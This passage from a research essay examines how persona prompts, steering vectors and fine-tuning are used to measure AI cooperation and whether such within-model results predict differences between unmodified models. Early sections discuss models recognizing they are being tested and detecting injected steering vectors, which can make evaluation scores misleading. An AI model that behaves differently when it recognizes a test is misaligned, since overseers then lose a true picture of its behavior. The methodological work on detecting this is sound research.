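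A score can also look more useful than it is if the model recognizes the tests. If a model treats both the prisoner's dilemma and the software task as tests of cooperation, it may behave well in both. The score would then predict behavior in the study but not in ordinary work. Some effects may exist only because the model knows the experiment. Bose found that several classic psychological effects appeared only when the prompt named the original study.

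Researchers can ask each variant whether it is being tested and compare the answers. They should ask before the variant has written anything, because writing style affects the result. In *EvalDetectBench*, every judge model rated the same Claude model's transcripts as the most like real use, and which model wrote a transcript explained about 11% of the variance in ratings. A persona that changes a model's style could have a similar effect.

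Researchers who study people sometimes tell a random group of participants what the study is about and see whether their behavior changes. The same check is easy to run on a model. If the model's behavior changes, it is probably responding to what the researchers are looking for. If it doesn't, either the purpose makes no difference or the model had already inferred it.

### Noticing the manipulation

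A model can read a persona prompt, but researchers usually assume it can't detect steering. So far, this is mostly true of models that haven't been trained to detect it. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) added vectors for concepts such as "London" to seven open-weight models and asked whether they had noticed anything. The models reported the vector at most 8% of the time. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a rate of about 20% for the larger Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, with almost no false alarms.

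Fine-tuning can teach models to detect steering vectors. The best of Rivera and Africa's seven models detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts it had not seen in training, and none of the seven reported a vector when there wasn't one. This ability didn't help them resist steering, and vectors that pushed toward a wrong answer succeeded 4 to 25 percentage points more often after the training than before. But the training itself changed the models, so these results don't show how a model that noticed steering without such training would react.

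These experiments reveal a weakness in the random-vector control. A trained Gemma 2 9B detected most concept vectors but reported only 6% of random vectors of the same length. If detecting the steering changes a model's behavior, a random vector usually won't produce that change. A better control for the effect of detection is a vector for a concept unrelated to cooperation, because the model is about as likely to detect it as a cooperation vector.

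Asking a steered model whether it noticed the steering can also mislead. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), adding a vector to Llama 3.1 8B made it more likely to answer "yes" when asked about an injected thought, but raised the probability of "yes" just as much for questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. The same shift could raise a cooperation score on a yes-or-no questionnaire, so "no" should be the cooperative answer to half the items.

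### One judge for everything

Many studies use a single AI model as the judge that checks the manipulation, rates the disposition and scores the outcome. Any bias the judge has then affects both the disposition rating and the outcome score. Suppose cooperativeness and the quality of an agent's work are unrelated, but the judge rates both higher when the agent writes politely. If politeness accounts for 30% of the variance in each rating, the two ratings will correlate at .30, and the disposition score will seem to predict how well the agent works.

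Ong and colleagues' side-effect study partly has this problem, because Gemma 4 31B both decided which vectors worked and rated their side effects. A judge from another developer, Qwen 3.6 27B, re-rated some of the answers, and its ratings had a rank correlation of .93 with Gemma's. Agreement with human ratings was weaker. Only 4 of the 15 behaviors checked met the minimum correlation of .70 that the researchers had set. The human check is itself weak, because each correlation rests on just 20 answers and the only human rater was a team member who corrected ratings drafted by a language model. Still, it shows that two AI judges can agree closely without necessarily agreeing with people.

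Knowing the persona may also bias a judge's ratings toward what it expects. Jung and Na (2026), in *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries*, had 32 personas talk to chatbots and rate them. Expert personas gave an average rating of .807 and novices .837. To test whether the experts were just stricter raters, another model, GLM-5, rated all 960 transcripts without seeing the personas or the original scores. It gave the experts' conversations .909 and the novices' .934, so most of the gap remained and the conversations themselves probably differed. However, GLM-5 had also played the personas in half of the conversations, so it was an independent judge only for the other half.

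Researchers can also limit what the judge has to decide. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), a model sees only the user's request and writes yes-or-no questions for checking whether a response is good. The judge then applies the same questions to answers written with and without a persona. The persona therefore can't influence the criteria, although it may still be obvious from the answer.

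It's safer to avoid a judge where possible. A program can count how many requests an agent answered and test whether the code it wrote works. For conversation, Song and colleagues measured the probability a model assigned to each of several prepared replies to real users' questions. When they gave models demographic personas, such as an older person or a right-wing voter, the changes in questionnaire scores resembled the differences between real groups of people (an average cosine of .60 on the longer values questionnaire), but the changes in the replies' probabilities did not (−.03). This method removes the judge's bias but covers only the prepared replies.

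### Choosing controls

Giving a model a persona can change its behavior regardless of the persona's traits. In *Measure what Matters* (2025), all eight personas lowered scores on EmoBench, a test of emotional intelligence, and raised scores on TruthfulQA. Someone who had tested only a cooperative persona might have concluded that cooperativeness makes a model more truthful. Also testing an irrelevant persona, such as one that describes a person's hobbies, would have revealed the mistake.

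A control with no persona can show whether personas caused an effect. Jung and Na found that the reliability of their panel's average rating rose from .29 with one persona to .93 with all 32. This did not require a variety of personalities, since identical agents with no persona produced almost the same increase, from .30 with one agent to .93 with 32.

The usual controls all leave some explanations open.

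| Control | What it can detect | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant persona | Effects of having any persona | Instructions and beliefs specific to the cooperative persona |
| Random vector | General disturbance of the model | Spillover from a meaningful vector, or a model noticing it |
| Paraphrases of the persona | Effects of one particular wording | Anything that every wording implies, such as friendly teammates |
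| A different judge | Quirks of the original judge | Biases that both judges share |

Using several kinds of manipulation provides a broader check. If capability holds and noise is small, the Wald estimate from each one is the true effect of the disposition, b, plus a term for side effects:

$$\frac{\Delta Y}{\Delta D} = b + \frac{\Delta S}{\Delta D}$$

Suppose a persona prompt raises a model's cooperation score by 30 points and its completed requests by 9, while steering raises them by 20 and 6. Both methods give an estimate of 0.30 more completed requests per point of cooperation. If both are wrong, their side effects must add the same amount per point. That would be quite a coincidence if the side effects have different causes, such as the model obeying the persona text under prompting and the vector disturbing its activations under steering.

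The methods often share flaws. Researchers may write a cooperative persona, build a steering vector from the answers it produces, and fine-tune another variant on the same answers. If those answers are unusually long and friendly, all three variants may become more talkative, and the estimates may agree for that reason rather than because the variants are more cooperative. It would be better to write the personas by hand, build the vector from moral dilemmas, and fine-tune on choices in games.

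Results are harder to interpret when two methods give different answers, as training and prompts did in the Thinking and Feeling experiments. Side effects could explain the difference, but so could a questionnaire that exaggerates the effect of prompts. A disposition score based on choices in a game would help separate these explanations, because a model can't raise it just by repeating its persona.

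Different manipulations can produce closely matching estimates that are all wrong because the tests themselves are flawed. This can happen if every variant recognizes the game as a test of cooperation, or if the same biased judge scores all of them.

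## Do within-model results predict differences between unmodified models?

People who choose an agent for a job usually compare different models rather than variants of one model. A within-model result helps them only if a difference in disposition predicts the same difference in behavior between models as it does between variants. The two relationships may differ, and one can even be positive while the other is negative.

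### Two slopes

In this invented example, researchers steer each of three models both away from and toward cooperation. Each cell gives the cooperation score in a prisoner's dilemma, then the percentage of colleagues' requests the model completes.

| Model | Steered away | Unmodified | Steered toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50, 34% | 70, 40% | 90, 46% |
| Medium | 30, 54% | 50, 60% | 70, 66% |
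| Strong | 10, 74% | 30, 80% | 50, 86% |

Within each model, one more point of cooperation score goes with .30 points more completed requests, but across the three unmodified models it goes with 1 point fewer. Perhaps the stronger models defect more because they can infer that defecting is to their advantage, and complete more requests because they are better at the work. Someone choosing among the three by cooperation score would therefore pick the one that completes the fewest requests, even though steering any of them toward cooperation would increase the number it completes.

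The difference comes from a<sub>m</sub>, the constant that all of a model's variants share. If D<sub>m</sub> is the unmodified model's disposition score and b is the slope within models, the slope across models is

$$b_{\text{between}} = b + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a_m, D_m)}{\mathrm{Var}(D_m)}$$

Subtracting .30 times each model's cooperation score from its completed requests gives constants of 19, 45 and 71. These constants fall by 1.30 points for each additional point of cooperation score, so the slope between models is .30 − 1.30 = −1.00. The within-model and between-model slopes are equal only if the constants are unrelated to the disposition scores, which is not guaranteed in real models.

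In these three models capability and cooperation are perfectly correlated, so even a good capability score couldn't separate their effects without the steered variants.

The agent records that Zhao and colleagues analyzed may contain a real example of this. One of their six patterns, which they call "responsible", is a habit of writing as if working alongside the reader, with words such as "we" and "please". Across 80 models, it correlates −.31 with success at the task. Release date could explain this even if courtesy doesn't make agents fail. The pattern correlates −.68 with release date, so a correlation of about .46 between release date and success would be enough to produce the −.31. Making one model write more courteously would be a much better test of whether courtesy affects success.

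### Estimating both slopes

A multilevel regression estimates the two slopes together. For variant v of model m, with D̄<sub>m</sub> as the average score of that model's variants, it is

$$Y_{mv} = \alpha + \beta_W (D_{mv} - \bar{D}_m) + \beta_B \bar{D}_m + u_m + w_m (D_{mv} - \bar{D}_m) + e_{mv}$$

β<sub>W</sub> is the average slope within models and β<sub>B</sub> the slope between them. The term u<sub>m</sub> allows each model to behave better or worse than its average score predicts, w<sub>m</sub> allows its slope to be steeper or flatter than average, and e<sub>mv</sub> is what remains for each variant. In the invented example, β<sub>W</sub> is .30 and β<sub>B</sub> is −1.00. An ordinary regression on all nine rows would give −.35, which describes neither relationship.

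The average D̄<sub>m</sub> depends partly on which manipulations the researchers chose. If a model already cooperates in nearly every round, most manipulations can only lower its score, so its average will understate how cooperative it normally is. In that case it's safer to estimate β<sub>B</sub> from the unmodified versions alone.

### Thousands of runs, four variants

It is easy to collect thousands of runs from each variant, but they add less information than their number suggests. Suppose each variant has quirks unrelated to its disposition, such as a persona wording that happens to make it thorough. If these quirks have a standard deviation of τ, single runs vary around their variant's average by σ, and researchers collect n runs per variant, the standard error of a variant's average is

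$$\sqrt{\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

With τ at 5 percentage points and σ at 40, the error is 6.4 points after 100 runs and 5.0 after 10,000. More runs make the average for that variant very precise, including the effect of its quirks, but they can't be used to predict how another equally cooperative persona would behave.

With four variants, a regression of average behavior on the disposition score has two degrees of freedom. The correlation would have to exceed .95 to be statistically significant, however many runs went into each average. If the regression treated all 40,000 runs as independent, a correlation of .02 could be significant.

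Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026), in *When artificial minds negotiate*, gave 17 open models five levels of a selfish persona and had them play the ultimatum game. Proposers could split €40 equally or keep €32 of it. They chose the equal split in 49.1% of about 170,000 decisions (95% interval 48.9% to 49.3%). That interval applies only to these 17 models and five persona levels. If the models' average rates had a standard deviation of 20 points, an interval for models in general would run from about 39% to 59%, even if we treated the 17 as unrelated, though they come from only five families.

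Researchers need many variants to estimate the slope within a model well, and many models to learn about differences between models. Adding paraphrases of each persona usually helps more than adding runs, and adding models helps even more if the aim is to predict a new model's behavior.

### Extreme manipulations inflate correlations

A correlation from manipulated variants can look far better than anything the same score could achieve among unmodified models. Suppose researchers set agreeableness to 1 in half of a model's variants and to 5 in the other half, and it correlates .80 with cooperation. The scores have a standard deviation of 2. For a slope b, a standard deviation of scores s and noise σ, the correlation is

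$$r = \frac{b\,s}{\sqrt{b^2 s^2 + \sigma^2}}$$

A correlation of .80 with s = 2 means that the noise, σ, is 1.5 times the slope, b. If both stay the same, we can calculate the correlation for groups whose scores vary less. The smaller spreads below come from the questionnaire that Sakai and colleagues gave to GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5, and from their human comparison sample.

| Group | Standard deviation of scores | Correlation with behavior |
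|---|---|---|
| Variants set to 1 or 5 | 2 | .80 |
| As varied as people in agreeableness | .72 | .43 |
| As varied as the three GPT models in neuroticism | .08 | .05 |
| As varied as the three GPT models in agreeableness | .02 | .01 |

The disposition has the same effect in every row, but researchers would need about 2,800 unmodified models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .05. The three GPT models may not differ in agreeableness at all. Their average scores were 4.24, 4.27 and 4.27, while one model's score varied between repetitions of the questionnaire with a standard deviation of .13 to .32.

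These figures assume that the relationship is a straight line, that noise is equal in every group, and that each variant's true agreeableness is the number in its prompt. They also assume that unmodified models differ in nothing else that affects cooperation. Other such differences would lower the correlation further if they were unrelated to agreeableness, but could raise it or reverse its sign if they were related.

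A score based on play is more likely to predict differences between unmodified models, because models differ much more in games than on questionnaires. In the 25-model study described below, cooperation rates have a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. If half of a model's variants always cooperate, half never do, and the cooperation rate correlates .80 with later behavior, the same calculation gives a correlation of .48 among unmodified models.

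In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026), all the agents ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash and had Big Five scores in their prompts. Assigned agreeableness correlated .55 with how often they cooperated. This within-model correlation depends on how widely the researchers spread the assigned scores, so it can't be used to predict the correlation across different models. Slopes are easier to compare than correlations. A study should report how many points behavior changes per point of score, and the range of scores it covered.

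### Capability as a moderator

A study that holds capability constant in one model measures the effect of the disposition at that level of capability. The effect may be larger or smaller in a stronger model, which makes capability a moderator. In the multilevel regression, researchers can let the slope depend on a model's capability C<sub>m</sub>:

$$\beta_{W,m} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 C_m$$

One model has one value of C<sub>m</sub>, so any number of its variants will leave β₁ unknown.

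Suppose steering makes both a weak and a strong agent try to answer 10 percentage points more of their colleagues' requests. If 40% of the weak agent's attempts succeed and 90% of the strong agent's do, completed requests rise by 4 and 9 points respectively. Steering changed cooperativeness equally, but the slope for completed requests is more than twice as large in the strong agent. Recording attempts separately from successes would show that this difference comes from the agents' success rates.

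Capability can also affect how far a manipulation moves the disposition. Wu and Henriksson, for instance, found that the same steering coefficient changed a small model's answers much more than a large one's. Researchers can correct for this difference by dividing the change in behavior by the change in score. The difference becomes a problem if they compare models by the strength of the manipulation they applied instead of the disposition they measured.

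How well a model adopts a prompted persona doesn't depend simply on its size. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues prompted 12 models toward seven levels of each of four dispositions, from −3 to +3, and used each model's choices to estimate the level it reached. For risk aversion, the intended and measured levels correlated at .90 or higher in 11 of the 12 models. The exception was the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, at .41, while the ordinary version of the same size reached .92. Reasoning training can't be the whole explanation, because three reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 all reached .95 or higher.

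Ferraz and colleagues tested models with 1 to 20 billion parameters. On average, fair offers fell from 91% with the least selfish persona to 17% with the most selfish. Llama 3.2 and Dolphin 3 came closest to the gentler gradient found in people, while larger versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 tended toward all-or-nothing strategies. A slope measured in Llama 3.2 would therefore poorly predict the behavior of the larger Gemma models. The slope also depended on the task. When the same models had to accept or reject an offer of €8, they accepted about 80% of the time whatever their persona, though their stated reasons changed.

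Almost all studies that steer or fine-tune a model use open-weight models, often small ones. If slopes change with capability, applying these studies' results to the strongest agents means extrapolating beyond the data. Researchers could at least test whether slopes change across the models they can modify.

### How much do unmodified models differ?

The broadest evidence on cooperation comes from *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (April 2026), which tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Ten of the games measured cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The options had neutral labels such as J and F, and the models had no system prompt. Average cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

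Some of this range comes from differences in the models' opponents. Nine frontier models played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, while the other 16 also played one another. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 93% of rounds after its opponent had cooperated, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 69%. Both rarely cooperated after a defection. But the opponent had just cooperated in 72% of Opus's rounds and only 50% of Haiku's. If Haiku's opponents had cooperated as often as Opus's did, Haiku would have cooperated in about 51% of rounds instead of 37%, closing nearly half of the gap between the two models. This adjustment may be too large, since Haiku's own defections probably provoked some of its opponents' defections.

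The paper calls the developer the dominant predictor of cooperation. Based on the rates in its table, the developer accounts for 40% of the variance among models, but randomly sorting the 25 models into groups of the same sizes would account for 25% on average. The evidence for a developer effect is therefore weaker than the 40% suggests. The four frontier Claude models do have similar cooperation rates, between 69% and 72%.

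It is less clear whether cooperation follows capability. The paper states that capability benchmarks can't reveal a model's cooperativeness, but it reports no regression of cooperation on capability scores. Against the same kinds of fixed opponents, cooperation rose from 23% in GPT-5.3 to 48% in GPT-5.4 but fell from 56% in Gemini 3 Pro to 36% in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Switching on extended reasoning improved strategic play in Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash but changed their cooperation by 2 points or less. These results fit poorly with the invented example, in which stronger models cooperate less.

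Some models' cooperation rates differ much more in the last of ten rounds, when no one can retaliate, than on average. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in that round, while Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell from 54% in round nine to 0%.

Open models also differ widely in how often they cooperate. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen cooperated in every round, Gemma and Falcon in over 87%, and Phi in 28% with a fixed partner and 50% when partners changed. Unlike Phi, people cooperated more with a fixed partner (56%) than when partners changed (29%). Several models were near 100%, though, so it would be hard to rank them by a cooperation score.

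Two studies from September 2026 looked at habits in agent work instead of games. Zhao and colleagues started with 318 features of how agents act and write, and removed average differences due to the task and the harness (the software that runs the agent and gives it tools). They kept a feature only if it was reliable within a task, models' values correlated at least .30 on average from one task to another, and differences between models accounted for at least 10% of its variance. Only 79 features met these modest requirements, and the six patterns come from them.

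The "planful" pattern, stating a plan at almost every step, correlates .38 with success, and they conclude that it directly aids success. But newer models are also more planful (.42), so, as with courtesy, other improvements in newer models could explain the correlation. Steering one model to plan more would show whether planning itself helps.

Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHabit*, ran 18 models three times each on 86 everyday tasks and classified their behavior in 23 ways, such as whether they ask the user questions or state their assumptions. They built a profile of each model from half of the tasks and compared it with profiles built from the other half. The closest profile belonged to the same model 90% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, and always to a model from the same family. So models have recognizable habits that carry over to new tasks. But these habits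 concern working style, and the study doesn't show that a disposition test could predict them. When 14 of the models described their own typical behavior, they named their most common habit in only 51% of cases, compared with 33% for random answers.

The same study provides some evidence that a manipulation can affect different models similarly. The researchers told Gemma 4 12B and Gemma 4 31B to adopt their rarest habits. Across 22 habits, the changes in the two models correlated at .91. Heavy use of decorative symbols rose by more than 80 points in both models, which could inflate the correlation, but the correlation is still .85 among the five other habits whose changes the paper lists individually. Both models belong to one family, so the agreement may not extend to other developers' models.

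Training was less successful at reproducing a natural difference between models. Song and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 4 12B on records of Claude Opus 5 at work, and Gemma's similarity to Opus went from .604 to .601 with supervised fine-tuning and .607 with DPO. If ordinary fine-tuning can't give one model another's habits, the variants researchers make may not differ from one another in the same ways unmodified models do. A slope that is correct for the variants could then be wrong for unmodified models.

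Some differences between unmodified models may be too small to use. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng et al., 2026) scored 14 models on how strongly their actions reflected moral values such as care and loyalty, and every model's average fell between 5.94 and 6.27. It also found that the harness changes an agent's values, so a comparison should run every model in the same harness.

### A combined study

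The direct way to test whether a within-model slope applies to unmodified models is to use it to forecast their behavior. None of the studies above does this, although *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* related game scores to teamwork across 41 models.

Researchers could start with a dozen open-weight models of different sizes and from different developers, and make ten variants of each with persona prompts, steering and fine-tuning. They would then run every variant through the games, capability check and software-team task described earlier. Mild manipulations would be best, because the slope should be estimated over the range of scores found in unmodified models. These data would give β<sub>W</sub> and show how much it changes with capability.

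The slope alone can't forecast a new model's behavior, because it predicts differences and the new model's constant is unknown. Capability has to supply the starting point. Let f(C) be the behavior that researchers would predict from capability alone, and g(C) the cooperation score that is typical at that capability, both fitted on one set of unmodified models. The forecast for another unmodified model is

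$$\hat{Y}_m = f(C_m) + \beta_W\,[D_m - g(C_m)]$$

Suppose models as capable as the new one complete 60% of requests and cooperate in 40% of rounds, and the new model cooperates in 70%. With a slope of .30, the new model is forecast to complete 60 + .30 × 30 = 69% of requests. If the model completes 68%, this forecast is off by 1 point, while a forecast from capability alone (60%) would have been off by 8.

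The researchers would fix the slope β<sub>W</sub> before they saw how any unmodified model behaved, so an improvement over capability alone couldn't come from fitting the slope to those models. They should also leave out all of a developer's models at once when they test the forecasts, because a forecast could otherwise succeed just because a model resembles others in its family. In the *AgentHabit* study, profiles within the GPT-5.6, Qwen and Gemma families had similarities of .91 to .93, compared with .80 across all pairs.

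The number of unmodified models would still limit the study. If cooperation rates among equally capable models have a standard deviation of 20 points, a slope of .30 would produce a standard deviation of 6 points in completed requests. If the total standard deviation in completed requests among these models is 15 points, the score should have a partial correlation of .40 with behavior. Detecting that correlation 80% of the time would take about 48 models, or more if many came from the same families.

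Measuring cooperation in that many models is affordable. The 25-model study cost $1,950 for 51,906 games, and its data and code are public. The battery by Romero and colleagues could supply a second measure, since it has about 300 three-option questions for each of 28 dispositions, including cooperativeness, altruism and agreeableness. Nobody has published model scores on it, and researchers would need to test the questions first. When a second AI model judged which levels of the disposition would lead to the right answer, it matched the intended range exactly on 31% of the questions and came within one level at both ends on 83%.

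It would also help to compare the forecast with one whose slope is fitted to unmodified models. If the within-model slope predicts behavior better than capability alone and about as well as the fitted slope, a developer could reasonably use the game score both to choose a model and to check the effect of changing it. If only the fitted slope improves on capability alone, the score is still useful for choosing between models, but probably because it correlates with something else that differs between them, such as the developer's training methods. Its predictions could then fail as soon as a developer changes those methods.

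A smaller version may be possible with existing data. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues recorded their 12 models' answers both without a persona and at the seven prompted levels. Risk aversion is the best candidate because the unprompted models had a standard deviation of about 1.2 on the −3 to +3 scale, compared with only about .4 for introversion and for answering without knowing. The researchers could use the prompted versions to estimate the slope between risk aversion and success on separate tasks, then use that slope to predict the unprompted models' success. Twelve models are too few for a firm answer, but they might be enough to reveal a slope with the wrong sign.
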